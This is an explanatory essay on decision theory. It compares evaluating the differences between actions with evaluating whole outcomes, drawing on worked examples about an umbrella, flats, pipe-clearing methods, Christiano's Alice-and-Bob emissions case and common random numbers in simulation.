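# Deciding between actions by evaluating their differences rather than whole outcomes

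## Total value, difference in value and the decision to stop comparing

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning a person or anything else that can deliberate and act, should choose between actions. On the standard account, the agent considers how likely and how good each action's possible results are, then picks the action that does best on average. It can make this comparison in two ways. In whole-outcome evaluation, the agent estimates the full value of each action's outcome and compares the totals. In difference evaluation, it estimates only how the consequences of two actions differ, without computing either total. For example, a tenant choosing between two flats on the same street can compare their rents and kitchens without estimating the value of living on that street.

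Evaluating the differences between actions is often less work than evaluating their whole outcomes, and the agent may be tempted to stop as soon as one action looks clearly better. If the calculation is complete and all values are finite, both methods give the same answer. Otherwise the answers can differ, and the agent may overlook a risk that would have changed its choice.

### Expected utility

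The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the standard theory with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. The actions are taking it and leaving it. The states are the facts outside the walker's control that affect how things turn out, here rain or no rain. An outcome is what an action leads to in a given state, such as being dry but encumbered. Each state has a probability, a number from 0 to 1 that many theorists read as the agent's degree of confidence, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is by the agent's lights. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might bring, weighted by probability:

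EU(A) = Σ p(s) · u(A, s)

Here p(s) is the probability of state s, u(A, s) is the utility of action A's outcome in that state, and Σ means the sum over all states.

| | Rain (p = 0.6) | No rain (p = 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Difference | +5 | −5 | +1 |

The walker should take the umbrella, because taking it scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. This result depends on the sizes of the gaps between the outcomes' values as well as on their order. If being wet were worth 2, being encumbered 4 and being dry and free 8, the walker would rank the three outcomes exactly as before, but leaving the umbrella would score 4.4 and taking it only 4.

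The zero point, however, is arbitrary. Adding 20 to every utility in the table makes the totals 25 and 24 but doesn't change the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) concludes that, without further assumptions, an option has utility only relative to other options. So an agent that works with differences loses nothing meaningful by never learning the totals.

### What cancels, and when

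Subtracting one expected utility from the other and grouping the terms by state gives an identity:

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ p(s) · [u(A, s) − u(B, s)]

For the umbrella, rain contributes 0.6 × 5 = +3 and dry weather contributes 0.4 × (−5) = −2. The running difference, the sum of the differences examined so far, is +3 after the first state and +1 after the second, which matches the difference in total value, 5 − 4. A shared effect, one that both actions have to the same degree, cancels out. If the fresh air is worth 20 with or without an umbrella, the walker can ignore it.

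In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman use "cancellation" to mean eliminating any state of the world in which both options yield the same outcome. The main argument for it is that only one state will actually occur, so it makes sense to judge the options separately in each state, and then only the states where they differ can matter. Tversky and Kahneman consider cancellation the least secure of the four main assumptions behind expected utility, because many theorists have rejected it.

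Much of that resistance goes back to an example the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as a draw among 100 tickets. In the first choice, the safe option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. In both choices, the risky option pays $2,400 less on one ticket and $100 more on 33 others, an average gain of $9. Yet many people choose the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. The usual defence is that winning nothing is worse when $2,400 was certain. If that is reasonable, an outcome common to both options can matter to the choice, and difference evaluation leaves out something people care about. Defenders of cancellation regard the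 pair of choices as inconsistent.

Even for someone who accepts cancellation, the identity holds only under certain conditions. Both expectations must be finite, since infinity minus infinity is undefined. The agent must weight utilities by their probabilities and sum over all the states. The identity also uses one probability, p(s), for both actions, and that assumption can fail when the choice of action is evidence about the state. In the Newcomb problem, a predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $1 million in a closed box only if she expected the chooser to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Whether or not the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. But those who take only the closed box will usually find the million in it, so a theorist who makes the probabilities conditional on the action recommends taking one box. When a state's probability differs between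 the two actions, an outcome they share in that state no longer cancels exactly.

Cancelling one part of an outcome, as opposed to a whole state, asks for something further. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a tenant score two flats on separate attributes:

| | Location | Size | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central flat | +2 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Suburban flat | −2 | +3 | −1 | 0 |
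| Difference | +4 | −4 | −2 | −2 |

This works only if the attributes contribute independently. Suppose the tenant also enters "short commute" and "can get up later", each worth +1 for the central flat and −1 for the other. The central flat now scores 2 points higher, but only because the tenant has counted its location three times.

The general condition, called strong separability, is that how someone ranks two options must not depend on the respects in which they agree. A tenant might prefer a larger central flat to a smaller one by the beach when both cost £500, but prefer the beach flat when both cost £400. The rent is the same within each pair, but this tenant cannot ignore it. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that complete and transitive preferences over at least three relevant attributes can be represented as a sum if and only if they are strongly separable (with a technical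 proviso for very large sets of options).

### Rival and baseline

"The difference an action makes" can mean its difference from a rival, the other action under consideration. It can also mean its difference from a baseline, the state or course of events with which an agent compares the action's consequences, such as doing nothing. Suppose staying at home is worth 7 to the walker. Taking the umbrella is worth 1 more than leaving it, but 2 less than staying at home. Someone who compared only the two walks would not learn that staying at home is better than both.

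The choice of comparison also determines which side effects count. A side effect is a consequence of an action that is not part of its goal. If the walker's boots will leave mud in the hall after either walk, the mud is a side effect of both and cancels when the two walks are compared. It counts in full when either walk is compared with staying at home. Some proposed penalties for the side effects of AI systems are measured relative to inaction for this sort of reason.

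Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, use both comparisons in a study of language models that decide whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. If the model's answer arrives after a deadline, the system rejects the sample by default. An answer's gain over that default is a comparison with a baseline, so an answer that agrees with the default gains nothing, even if it is sound. The paper also compares the model's slower "thinking" mode with its fast mode, which is a comparison between rivals.

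If an agent measures both actions from the same baseline and values gains and losses in proportion to their size, the baseline cancels when it subtracts one result from the other. The baseline does not cancel in Tversky and Kahneman's account, where people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a given change matters less the further it is from that point. Going from a $100 gain to a $200 gain feels larger than going from $1,100 to $1,200, so moving the reference point by $1,000 changes how much the same $100 matters.

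### Stopping before the end

*Bounded Rationality*, a later chapter of the same textbook, points out that expected utility theory specifies which action to choose but not how to find it. The theory therefore doesn't require an agent to calculate the whole sum, and in most realistic problems the full calculation is infeasible. If the world can be in any of 100 states at each of ten steps, there are 10²⁰ possible histories. Agents therefore prune, leaving some possible futures unexamined, such as everything beyond the next few steps. They also need a stopping rule, the condition under which they stop evaluating and act.

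A correct method can still give the wrong answer if its stopping rule is careless. If the tenant compares locations first and stops there, the running difference is +4 and the tenant chooses the central flat, although the full comparison favours the suburban one by 2. Starting with cost would have given the right answer straight away.

An agent can soundly stop comparing only when nothing it has left unexamined could reverse the choice, so it needs some limit on how much the remaining outcomes could change the difference. Suppose the walker has considered only rain and has a running difference of +3. If the walker knows only that utilities lie between 0 and 10, dry weather could contribute as little as 0.4 × (−10) = −4, which would reverse the choice, so it is too early to stop. If the walker also knows that carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, dry weather can contribute no less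 than 0.4 × (5 − 10) = −2, and the walker can stop. The same limits would let an agent stop early when comparing totals, so early stopping is not unique to evaluating differences.

Insisting on soundness can cost more than the mistakes it prevents. A looser rule looks at the value of computation, the expected gain from further thought, through a better choice, minus its cost. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) sets this out one step at a time. Let V(t) be the expected utility of stopping after t units of thought and acting on the best answer so far, and let κ be the cost of one more unit. The agent continues as long as

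E[V(t + 1)] − V(t) > κ

where E marks an expected value. Suppose the walker thinks dry weather will probably contribute −2 but gives a one-in-four chance to −4. In the second case the running difference would end at −1, and leaving the umbrella would be better by 1. Looking therefore has an expected gain of 0.25, and it is worth doing only if it costs less than that. Thought that could not change the choice gains nothing on this measure.

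A fixed time limit may cut off thinking in the cases where it matters most. Barazandeh and colleagues collected answers to 1,200 simulated decisions from Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, and applied a deadline of 2.1 seconds. Accepting a good sample was worth about +1, accepting a bad one about −1, and rejecting about 0. The answers the model gave after thinking that met the deadline were worth about 0.05 more on average than rejecting the sample. The late ones would have been worth about 0.25 more. The tasks were artificial, so the value of every answer could be calculated exactly, but any time limit could have the same problem.

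One response to uncertain deadlines is an anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted at any moment for its best answer so far and tends to give better answers the longer it runs. Dean and Boddy (1988) coined the term in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. Their example is a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt and is more likely to classify an object correctly the longer it studies the image. A running difference also gives an answer at any moment, whichever action is ahead, but that answer may not improve steadily. If the tenant compares cost first, then location, then size, the running difference goes −2, +2, −2, so the tenant would choose correctly after cost, wrongly after location and correctly again after size.

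Pruning causes a separate problem when the agent examines the futures of one action more fully than those of another. Suppose the walker works out the value of taking the umbrella in both kinds of weather but considers leaving it only in rain, and adds nothing for the missing case. The totals are 5 for taking it and 0 for leaving it. Subtracting 20 from every utility should not change which action is better, but the totals become −15 for taking it and 0.6 × (−20) = −12 for leaving it, so leaving it now appears better. If the walker had considered only rain for both actions, the running difference would have been +3 on either scale. Comparing state by state offers some protection, since each difference needs a value from both actions, but an agent can still think mainly of states in which one action does well.

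### Where the two methods can part

Difference evaluation and whole-outcome evaluation can lead to different choices, or go wrong in different ways, under five conditions:

- The agent cuts its evaluation short. Whatever it has not reached has no influence, so the order in which it looks at things can decide the choice.
- Its estimates are noisy. An error common to both actions vanishes on subtraction, while independent errors in two separate totals add up.
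- It searches one action more than the other. A remote disaster or windfall may then appear on one side only.
- It weighs differences non-linearly, for instance by giving large ones more than their proportional share. The weighted differences can then favour one action while the totals favour the other.
- The totals are infinite or undefined. Differences may still be finite, and the philosopher Mark Colyvan has proposed a rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes, that ranks actions by the right-hand side of the identity alone; Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our evidence about the future plausibly puts us in a situation where ordinary expected values cannot rank our options at all.

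In practice, several of these conditions tend to occur together, which makes it easy to blame the wrong one. If an agent compares two actions, stops early and misses a serious risk, the risk may have cancelled out because both actions shared it, the agent may have stopped one step too soon, or it may have looked hard at only one action. A baseline addresses the first problem, a better stopping rule the second, and a more even search the third. Anyone assessing donors, doctors, game-playing programs or AI systems should therefore ask whether differencing, stopping or uneven search changes what the agent takes into account.

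## Comparing two courses of action side by side: a forum proposal and its objections

On 6 March 2012, a software developer writing as Dmytry posted "Which drives can survive intelligence's self modification?" on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The comments turned to how a machine should represent the value of its options. If it stored that value as a number with no upper limit, it might try to acquire ever more memory to hold the number. Dmytry thought an agent could instead compare the futures of two actions directly and stop once it was clear which was better. Another commenter thought this was the wrong way to build a mind. Between them, they raised most of the practical questions about evaluating differences.

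### The proposal

Dmytry pointed out that some choices need no arithmetic. Anyone who likes ice cream and tea will take both over nothing, without working out what either is worth. The choice between ice cream with tea and cake with coffee is harder if you prefer ice cream to cake but coffee to tea. Neither option is better on both counts, so you have to weigh one preference against the other.

For actions with longer consequences, the possible futures form a tree, which branches wherever events could go more than one way. Dmytry proposed working through both trees together instead of finding a total for each, roughly like this:

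1. Start a tree of possible futures for each of the two actions.
2. Pick a branch in one tree and find its counterpart in the other.
3. If the two branches are identical, skip them, without following them further or putting a value on them.
4. If they differ, estimate how much better or worse the first one is, weight this by probability and add it to the running difference.
5. If it is now clear enough whether the difference is above or below zero, stop and take the action that is ahead.
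6. Otherwise, follow this pair of branches further or move on to another pair.

Steps 3 and 5 save work for unrelated reasons, since step 3 helps only if the two actions have something in common, while step 5 would help even if they didn't.

Step 3 also takes some judgement, because two actions will rarely lead to futures that match in every detail. Closing a road for a day, for example, changes who meets whom. "Identical" therefore has to mean alike in everything the agent cares about, as far as it can foresee. If the agent wrongly treats two branches as alike, it will miss a real difference however long it calculates.

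### Is it worth the trouble?

Dmytry's main argument was speed, and the main example came from computer graphics. Dmytry had worked on software that generated landscapes from a mathematical function, drawing rock wherever the function was below zero and air everywhere else. The function was very slow to calculate, but the picture depended only on its sign. The solution was to rewrite the function to return only the result of the comparison with zero, and to stop as soon as that result was certain. If the sum so far is −30 and the remaining terms can add at most 5, the point is rock and the calculation can stop.

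This is a good example of early stopping, but it has little to do with differencing, since the program compares a single function with zero. It is also an unusually safe case. A programmer who writes a function can often work out how much the remaining terms could add. Someone choosing between actions in the real world seldom has such a firm limit, and for those choices Dmytry asked only that the agent be "sufficiently certain" of the sign. (Some game-playing programs are closer to the graphics case, because they stop searching when the limits on two moves' values no longer overlap.)

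The other commenter replied that utility functions are simple, and that trying to compare utilities before calculating them is premature optimisation. Programmers have long warned that "premature optimisation is the root of all evil" (Oldwood, 2017), because code written for speed is often harder to read and correct, and programmers waste effort on parts that were never slow. The commenter recommended writing simple software first, then using a profiler, which measures where a program spends its time, to find out what needs speeding up.

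Part of the disagreement was about what "utility" meant. A chess program can quickly score a single position, perhaps by counting pieces. The value of a move takes far longer to calculate, because it depends on all the positions that might follow. The commenter meant the score of a position, while Dmytry meant the value of a move. After Dmytry explained this, the commenter agreed that the value of an action was harder to calculate, but still wanted to keep the tree of futures separate from their values. Dmytry doubted that this would help much, because cutting improbable branches from the tree makes the action's calculated value less accurate, whichever part of the program does the cutting. Even the value of one future is uncertain, because the agent has to predict that future first.

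Dmytry also argued that a profiler can't show that a better method exists. Suppose a program removes duplicates from a list by comparing every entry with every other. A profiler might show that the comparisons take most of the time, and the programmer might make each one faster. It wouldn't show that the programmer could sort the list first, which puts the duplicates next to each other. For a million entries, sorting first replaces about 500 billion comparisons with something like 20 million.

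Dmytry had seen the same thing in a programming contest, where entrants had ten seconds to render light reflecting inside ellipsoids. The organisers had made their reference image by firing simulated photons at random for about ten hours. That method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of photons, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many photons. The best entrants fired their photons in organised patterns, and their error shrank in proportion to 1/n, so the same improvement took only ten times as many photons. By Dmytry's account, their ten-second images were much more accurate than the reference.

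Dmytry was right about profilers, but whether differencing is an improvement on this scale depends on how much the two actions have in common. Suppose events can go ten ways at each of six steps, so that each action has a million possible futures. If the actions lead to different results in only one of the ten branches at the first step, an agent that skips the other nine has 200,000 futures to examine instead of two million. If they differ in every branch, step 3 saves no work. The agent also has to recognise that two branches are alike without exploring them, which may be difficult.

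The two also disagreed about how people choose between actions. Dmytry said that people predict the changes an action will make, and compare alternatives by listing pros and cons side by side. The commenter answered that people must be predicting nearly everything they sense, because they notice when almost any of it is surprising. If so, skipping shared branches may save less work than Dmytry hoped, since the agent has already predicted much of what it skips, but it would still save evaluating those branches. The commenter didn't deny that people take shortcuts, but thought human minds were too messy to be a good model for a machine.

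### Clearing a pipe

Suppose a water company can clear a blocked pipe with a chemical (A) or a machine (B). The chemical is faster and cheaper, but it smells, and there is a 2% chance that it will get into a river and do damage worth 1,000. The scores below are relative to leaving the pipe blocked, which scores 0.

| | Chemical (A) | Machine (B) | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water flows again | +150 | +150 | 0 |
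| Traffic disruption | −40 | −40 | 0 |
| Speed | −2 | −8 | +6 |
| Cost | −4 | −7 | +3 |
| Smell | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| River damage (2% × −1,000) | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Total | +83 | +95 | −12 |

The company should use the machine. Evaluating only the differences gives this answer with less work, because it can skip the first two rows. It may not need both figures in the other rows either, since a manager might know that the machine takes two days longer without knowing exactly how long either method takes.

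Now suppose the company's stopping rule is to choose as soon as one method leads by at least 8. The chemical leads by 6 on speed, which is not enough, and by 9 once cost is added. The company therefore uses the chemical without estimating the other two items, even though the chemical is worse by 12 when all four are counted.

A more careful company knows that the unexamined items could add up to as much as 25 in either direction. With the running difference at +9, the final difference could be anywhere from −16 to +34, so the company has to keep examining items. Smell lowers the running difference to +8, but the river could still reverse the choice. Counting the river brings the difference to −12. No items remain, so the company picks the machine.

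It would be easy to blame differencing for the first company's mistake, but comparing totals would have led to the same one:

| | Stops after speed and cost | Examines every item |
|---|---|---|
| Compares totals | A +104, B +95: picks the chemical | A +83, B +95: picks the machine |
| Compares differences | +9: picks the chemical | −12: picks the machine |

The choice depends on the column, not the row. Stopping early means losing the river, however the company does its calculations.

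The top left cell assumes that the company builds up both totals in step, one item at a time. If it instead finished the machine's total first, at +95, and then ran out of time just before it reached the river in the chemical's column, it would compare 95 with 103 and choose the chemical. Dmytry also argued that working side by side removes this bias, which comes from uneven pruning.

But pruning both trees equally can also favour one action. Suppose the company looks one month ahead for both methods, and the chemical would take six weeks to reach the river. The cut-off then leaves out a loss of 20 for the chemical and nothing for the machine.

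As with the tenant's flats, the order of the items matters. If the company starts with the river, the running difference is −20 after one item. If it also knows that speed, cost and smell together can't add more than 15, it can soundly stop there instead of evaluating all four items. A careful stopping rule can therefore be quick if the agent begins with whatever could matter most.

That takes some prior knowledge, as does the limit of 25. To set a limit that allows for damage to the river, someone has to know that the river is at risk and roughly how bad the damage could be. A company that had never thought of the river might assume that only smell was left to consider, and that smell could count for 2 at most. It would then stop at +9 and believe it had good reason to.

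### Certain of what?

Dmytry's stopping condition, being sufficiently certain that the difference is above or below zero, can mean two things. It might refer to the difference in expected value, which is −12. Or it might refer to the difference that will actually result once the company has acted. There is a 98% chance that the chemical never reaches the river, and in that case it turns out better than the machine by 8. In the other 2% of cases it turns out worse by 992. The average is

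0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × (−992) = −12

A company that wants to be 95% sure of picking the method that turns out better will therefore choose the chemical, even after examining every item. It is counting how often the chemical does better and ignoring how much worse it can do. To maximise expected utility, it would need to be certain about the average instead.

Pruning by probability causes a similar mistake. If the company ignores anything less than 5% likely, it leaves out the 2% risk to the river, and the remaining items favour the chemical by 8. Ignoring that risk would be safe if the damage could never exceed 50, since it would then contribute at most 1. But with possible damage of 1,000, the risk contributes 20, which outweighs the 8. The agent therefore needs at least a rough idea of the stakes on a branch before pruning it.

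### Storing the result

The other commenter's most specific objection was that relative utilities are hard to store and compare with other courses of action. Suppose that, after the company has compared the chemical with the machine, an engineer suggests a water jet (C), which needs no road closure but is slower and more expensive:

| | Machine (B) | Water jet (C) | C − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water flows again | +150 | +150 | 0 |
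| Traffic disruption | −40 | 0 | +40 |
| Speed | −8 | −10 | −2 |
| Cost | −7 | −20 | −13 |
| Total | +95 | +120 | +25 |

If the company has kept its totals, it only needs to evaluate the jet and compare 120 with 95 and 83. If it has kept only the difference between the first two methods, it has to look at the machine again. It skipped traffic the first time because both methods caused the same disruption. The jet causes none, so the company now has to estimate that disruption. Skipping an effect that two options share may therefore only postpone the work of estimating it.

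Still, complete differences are easier to reuse than the objection suggests. The jet is better than the machine by 25, and the machine is better than the chemical by 12, so the jet is better than the chemical by 37. The company can keep one option as a reference and store every other option's difference from it. With the machine as the reference, the chemical scores −12 and the jet +25. The company can then compare any two options by subtracting their scores, as it would with totals.

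The objection is stronger when the agent stops early, because it knows which option is better but not by how much. This may be enough if the agent only wants the best option. It can keep the best option so far and compare each new one with it, which takes nine comparisons for ten options. But suppose the agent has found that the machine beats both the chemical and a fourth method, and then the machine breaks down. The agent doesn't know which of the other two is better and has to make a new comparison between them.

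Mistakes from early stopping also carry over into the ranking. Suppose the company that stops once one option leads by at least 8 compares speed first, then cost. After comparing both, it prefers the chemical to the machine by 9. After comparing speed alone, it prefers the machine to the jet by 15 and the chemical to the jet by 8. It therefore ranks them chemical, machine, jet, which is the reverse of the correct order.

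### A harm that both methods share

Even a complete comparison of two actions can miss a serious harm that both would cause. If the chemical and the machine would each shake loose old lead deposits inside the pipe, some of the lead would reach people's drinking water, a harm of −500. The chemical would then be worth −417 and the machine −405. The difference would still be −12, so the company would still use the machine.

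This time differencing is responsible. A longer analysis would not help, because the lead cancels however carefully the company works. If the company had to use one of the two methods, leaving out the lead would do no harm, since it couldn't affect the choice. But the company could also leave the pipe alone, which is worth 0, or 405 better than the machine. A difference of −12 looks like a minor decision between two similar methods, so it gives the company no reason to look for a third option.

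Evaluating whole outcomes exposes a shared harm only if the agent knows what a good or bad total looks like, either because zero has a meaning or because the agent remembers how other projects scored. Here, a total of −405 is alarming because 0 stands for leaving the pipe blocked. If the company had set its zero 1,000 points lower, the same two methods would score 583 and 595, and neither total would look alarming.

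An obvious repair is to add "do nothing" to the list of options and compare the winner with it. Whether this works depends on what happens if the company leaves the pipe alone:

| If the company does nothing | Do nothing | Machine | Machine − do nothing | Does the lead show up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lead stays in the pipe | 0 | −405 | −405 | Yes, and it decides the choice |
| The lead gets into the water anyway | −500 | −405 | +95 | No, it cancels |
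| The lead stays put, but the pipe bursts | −600 | −405 | +195 | Yes, but the machine still wins |

In the first case the repair works, and the company leaves the pipe alone. In the second the repair fails, because doing nothing has the same harm as the other two options. The machine is still 95 ahead, as it was before the lead was considered. Suppose the company could also lay a new pipe, which would cost far more and block the road for longer but would remove the lead, for a total of −70. That is 335 better than the machine, but the comparison with doing nothing doesn't show that a new pipe is worth considering.

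The third case is in between. Doing nothing is so bad that using the machine is better, but the company can see from the −500 in its list that this is the machine's largest drawback. That gives the company a reason to look for a method that avoids this drawback, and it might think of the new pipe. The extra option improves the company's information without changing which of the three it prefers.

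Adding an option doesn't fix a careless stopping rule, either. In the first case, a company that compares the machine with doing nothing might start with the most obvious item, the return of the water supply, which puts the machine ahead by 150. If the company stops comparing once either option is ahead by 8 or more, it never considers the lead in the water.

A more direct repair would change step 3 so that the agent notes any large shared effect before skipping it. The company would still leave the lead out of the running difference between the chemical and the machine, but it would record that both methods do serious harm. This would work in all three cases, including the one where doing nothing is just as harmful. It would use up some of the time that differencing saves, because the agent has to judge the size of shared effects. A rough estimate would be enough, since the company only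 needs to know that the harm is in the hundreds when the methods differ by 12.

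## Two interventions estimated separately or head to head

The water company knew every score in its table exactly, but real estimates contain errors. Paul Christiano argued in *Estimates vs. Head to head comparisons* (2013) that these errors can make it a mistake to estimate two options separately, even for someone with time to estimate both in full. He made the case with a story about two people choosing how to cut carbon emissions.

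### Alice and Bob

Alice and Bob have a year to choose between two interventions, X and Y, which both do good by reducing emissions. To save time, Alice studies X and Bob studies Y. Each estimates how many tons of emissions the intervention would prevent. Because they care about people's quality of life, each also estimates how much preventing a ton would improve it. Each then multiplies the two estimates, and they choose the intervention with the larger product.

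Both products are unbiased, meaning they are right on average. A ton is worth the same whichever intervention prevents it, so X is better exactly when it prevents more tons. But Alice and Bob each estimated the value of a ton separately, and any difference between their estimates affects the choice.

Suppose X prevents 110 tons and Y prevents 100, and Alice and Bob know these figures exactly. A ton is really worth $100. Their estimates of that value have a log error of 0.3, meaning that the natural logarithm of the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3. About two estimates in three fall within 30% of the truth. If Alice values X at $90 a ton and Bob values Y at $120 a ton, X appears to be worth $9,900 and Y $12,000. They choose Y and prevent 10 tons fewer than they could have.

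They make this mistake whenever Bob's value per ton is more than 1.1 times Alice's. The logarithm of 1.1 is about 0.095. The difference between two independent log errors has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42. If the errors follow a normal distribution,

P(Y wins) = Φ(−0.095 / 0.42) ≈ 0.41

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The worse option wins 41% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. If Alice and Bob use one shared value v, the worse option never wins, because 110v is greater than 100v for any positive v. The shared value doesn't even have to be accurate. They would make the right choice with a value of $5 a ton.

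A larger gap between the interventions makes the mistake rarer but more expensive:

| X prevents | Y prevents | Chance of choosing Y | Tons lost by choosing Y | Average loss in tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100 | 41% | 10 | 4.1 |
| 150 | 100 | 17% | 50 | 8.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 5% | 100 | 5.1 |

So Alice and Bob choose wrongly most often when the two interventions are nearly equally good, which is when a mistake matters least. Separate estimates do the most harm when the real gap between the interventions is about as large as the noise in the estimates.

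A log error of 0.3 is mild for an estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, put it at $185, while *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* gives $66 from another model, DICE-2023. If Alice used the lower figure and Bob the higher one, X would have to prevent 2.8 times as many tons as Y to rank higher. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* gives values from $26 to $1,800, depending partly on the discount rate, which determines how much less future harm counts than present harm. People can disagree about that rate indefinitely, but Alice and Bob don't need to settle it if both interventions prevent their emissions at the same time.

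### Cancelling errors on purpose

The general rule concerns variance, the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. If X and Y now stand for the two estimates,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive when the two estimates tend to be too high together and too low together. Independent estimates have a covariance of zero, so the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances.

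An error of about $30 on a value of $100 a ton gives Alice's total a standard deviation of $3,300 and Bob's a standard deviation of $3,000. If their errors are independent, the difference between the totals has a standard deviation of about $4,460, more than four times the real difference of $1,000. If Alice and Bob use the same value per ton, the covariance is 3,300 × 3,000 and the standard deviation of the difference falls to $300. The remaining uncertainty is only about how much better X is.

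People who run simulations use the same device, called common random numbers. Suppose researchers simulate an epidemic many times with a vaccine policy and many times without it. Chance events, such as who meets whom, make the results vary, and a few unlucky runs can hide the policy's effect. With common random numbers, the researchers pair each run that includes the policy with one that doesn't, and use the same chance events in both. Bad luck then adds infections to both runs, and mostly cancels out when the researchers subtract one result from the other.

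Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the benefit of pairing in a simulated economy of 100 households, where a government learned to set taxes either with or without a universal basic income. Sharma ran both versions with each of 22 seeds (a seed is a number that fixes all the chance events in a run). When the government aimed for both high output and low inequality, basic income reduced the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039 on average. Comparing the runs in pairs gave a 95% confidence interval of −0.052 to −0.027 for the change. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which leaves it unclear whether inequality fell. It would take about 20 times as many independent runs to get the narrower interval.

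The estimate that a ton of carbon dioxide does $185 of damage also comes from a paired comparison. Rennert and colleagues ran their model of the climate and the economy to the year 2300, then ran it again with a small pulse of extra emissions in 2020 and nothing else changed. At $185 a ton, the pulse did about $68 million of damage. Two separately sampled futures of the world economy would differ by far too much for anyone to detect a $68 million effect.

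Pairing works only if matching events get the same random number. In *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) show how easily this fails, using the example of a program that takes random numbers in order from a fixed sequence. The first number decides whether person 1 catches a disease. If so, the second sets the incubation period, and person 2 gets the third. If a vaccine protects person 1, there is no incubation period to set, so person 2 gets the second number instead and may fall ill just because the sequence has shifted.

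The remedy is to attach each random number to a particular event, but someone still has to decide which events in the two runs are the same. For example, if a patient sees a different health worker in the second run, that could count as the same appointment, with the same random number, or as a new one. Buffalo and colleagues regard this as a modelling choice that no program can make automatically. Dmytry's agent would have to make the same choice each time it looked for a branch's counterpart in the other tree.

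The benefit also depends on how similar the two simulated futures are. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, note that random noise can hide small changes between simulations of health and disease. Pairing works well for small changes because the two runs stay nearly alike. The runs have more chances to diverge when a policy affects many people or a simulation covers many decades, which tends to lower the covariance and therefore the benefit. *A Hybrid Tabu Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization* (2025) reports that variance fell by only 10.2% in a runway-scheduling simulation.

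Pairing can also make the estimate less precise. A wet year makes flood defences more valuable and irrigation less so. If researchers simulate both projects with the same rainfall, the covariance between their benefits is negative, and the estimated difference is noisier than it would be with independent runs.

### Would better estimators avoid the problem?

Alice and Bob could compare their work, notice that they have both estimated the value of a ton, and use the average of the two figures for both interventions. Christiano agrees that this would solve their problem, but points out that realistic estimates rarely contain exactly the same step. Estimates for a health programme and a school programme in a poor country might share no steps, but both would depend on how society there works and what happens in the long run, so their errors would be related in ways that are hard to trace. Using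 one estimate to correct the other could be complicated, and would lead to further corrections. Christiano doubts that anyone could be sure of finishing unless they were logically omniscient, meaning that they knew everything that follows from what they already believe.

One person might make both estimates more consistently than two people would. Christiano expected this to help, but not enough, and suspected that everyone gives different answers when they estimate the same thing twice. There is good evidence for this. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, asked students questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a student's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess, which could not happen if the student made the same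 error both times.

Professionals are inconsistent too. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen asked seven experienced software professionals for sixty estimates of how long programming tasks would take. Six tasks appeared twice, at least a month apart. The higher of a person's two estimates exceeded the lower by 71% on average, with a median of 50%. One person estimated a task at 80 hours and later at 30. The median gap between Alice's and Bob's values per ton would be smaller, at about 33%, though seven people is a small sample.

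Taking differences doesn't remove this kind of noise if the agent estimates each option afresh every time. A commenter on *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons* demonstrated this with a short program. Three options, X, Y and Z, were each worth 0.5, but each measurement returned a random number between 0 and 1. The differences X − Y, Y − Z and Z − X should add up to zero. In the commenter's run they added up to −0.424, because each option's measured value changed from one comparison to the next. The water company could compare any two methods by subtracting their stored differences only because its scores never changed.

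*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that people's numeric scores are often much noisier than their direct judgements of which of two items is better. But a direct judgement carries less information than a pair of scores, so it is preferable only when its noise is low enough to make up for that.

The remaining objection is that the example is too neat, because real interventions seldom share a factor that cancels exactly. Christiano replied that people can still break a comparison into parts. Someone choosing between two health programmes can set aside how much health matters, then ask which programme reaches more people and which helps each person more.

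As another commenter noted, even Alice and Bob's problem is less simple if the interventions have different costs. If X costs $1,200 more than Y, its extra 10 tons justify the expense only if a ton is worth more than $120. Y is therefore the better choice at $66 a ton and X at $185, so Alice and Bob now have to estimate what a ton is worth. They should still use the same estimate for both interventions. If $185 is correct and the log error is 0.3 as before, they would choose wrongly about 7% of the time with a shared estimate, compared with about 47% with separate estimates.

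### What separate estimates require

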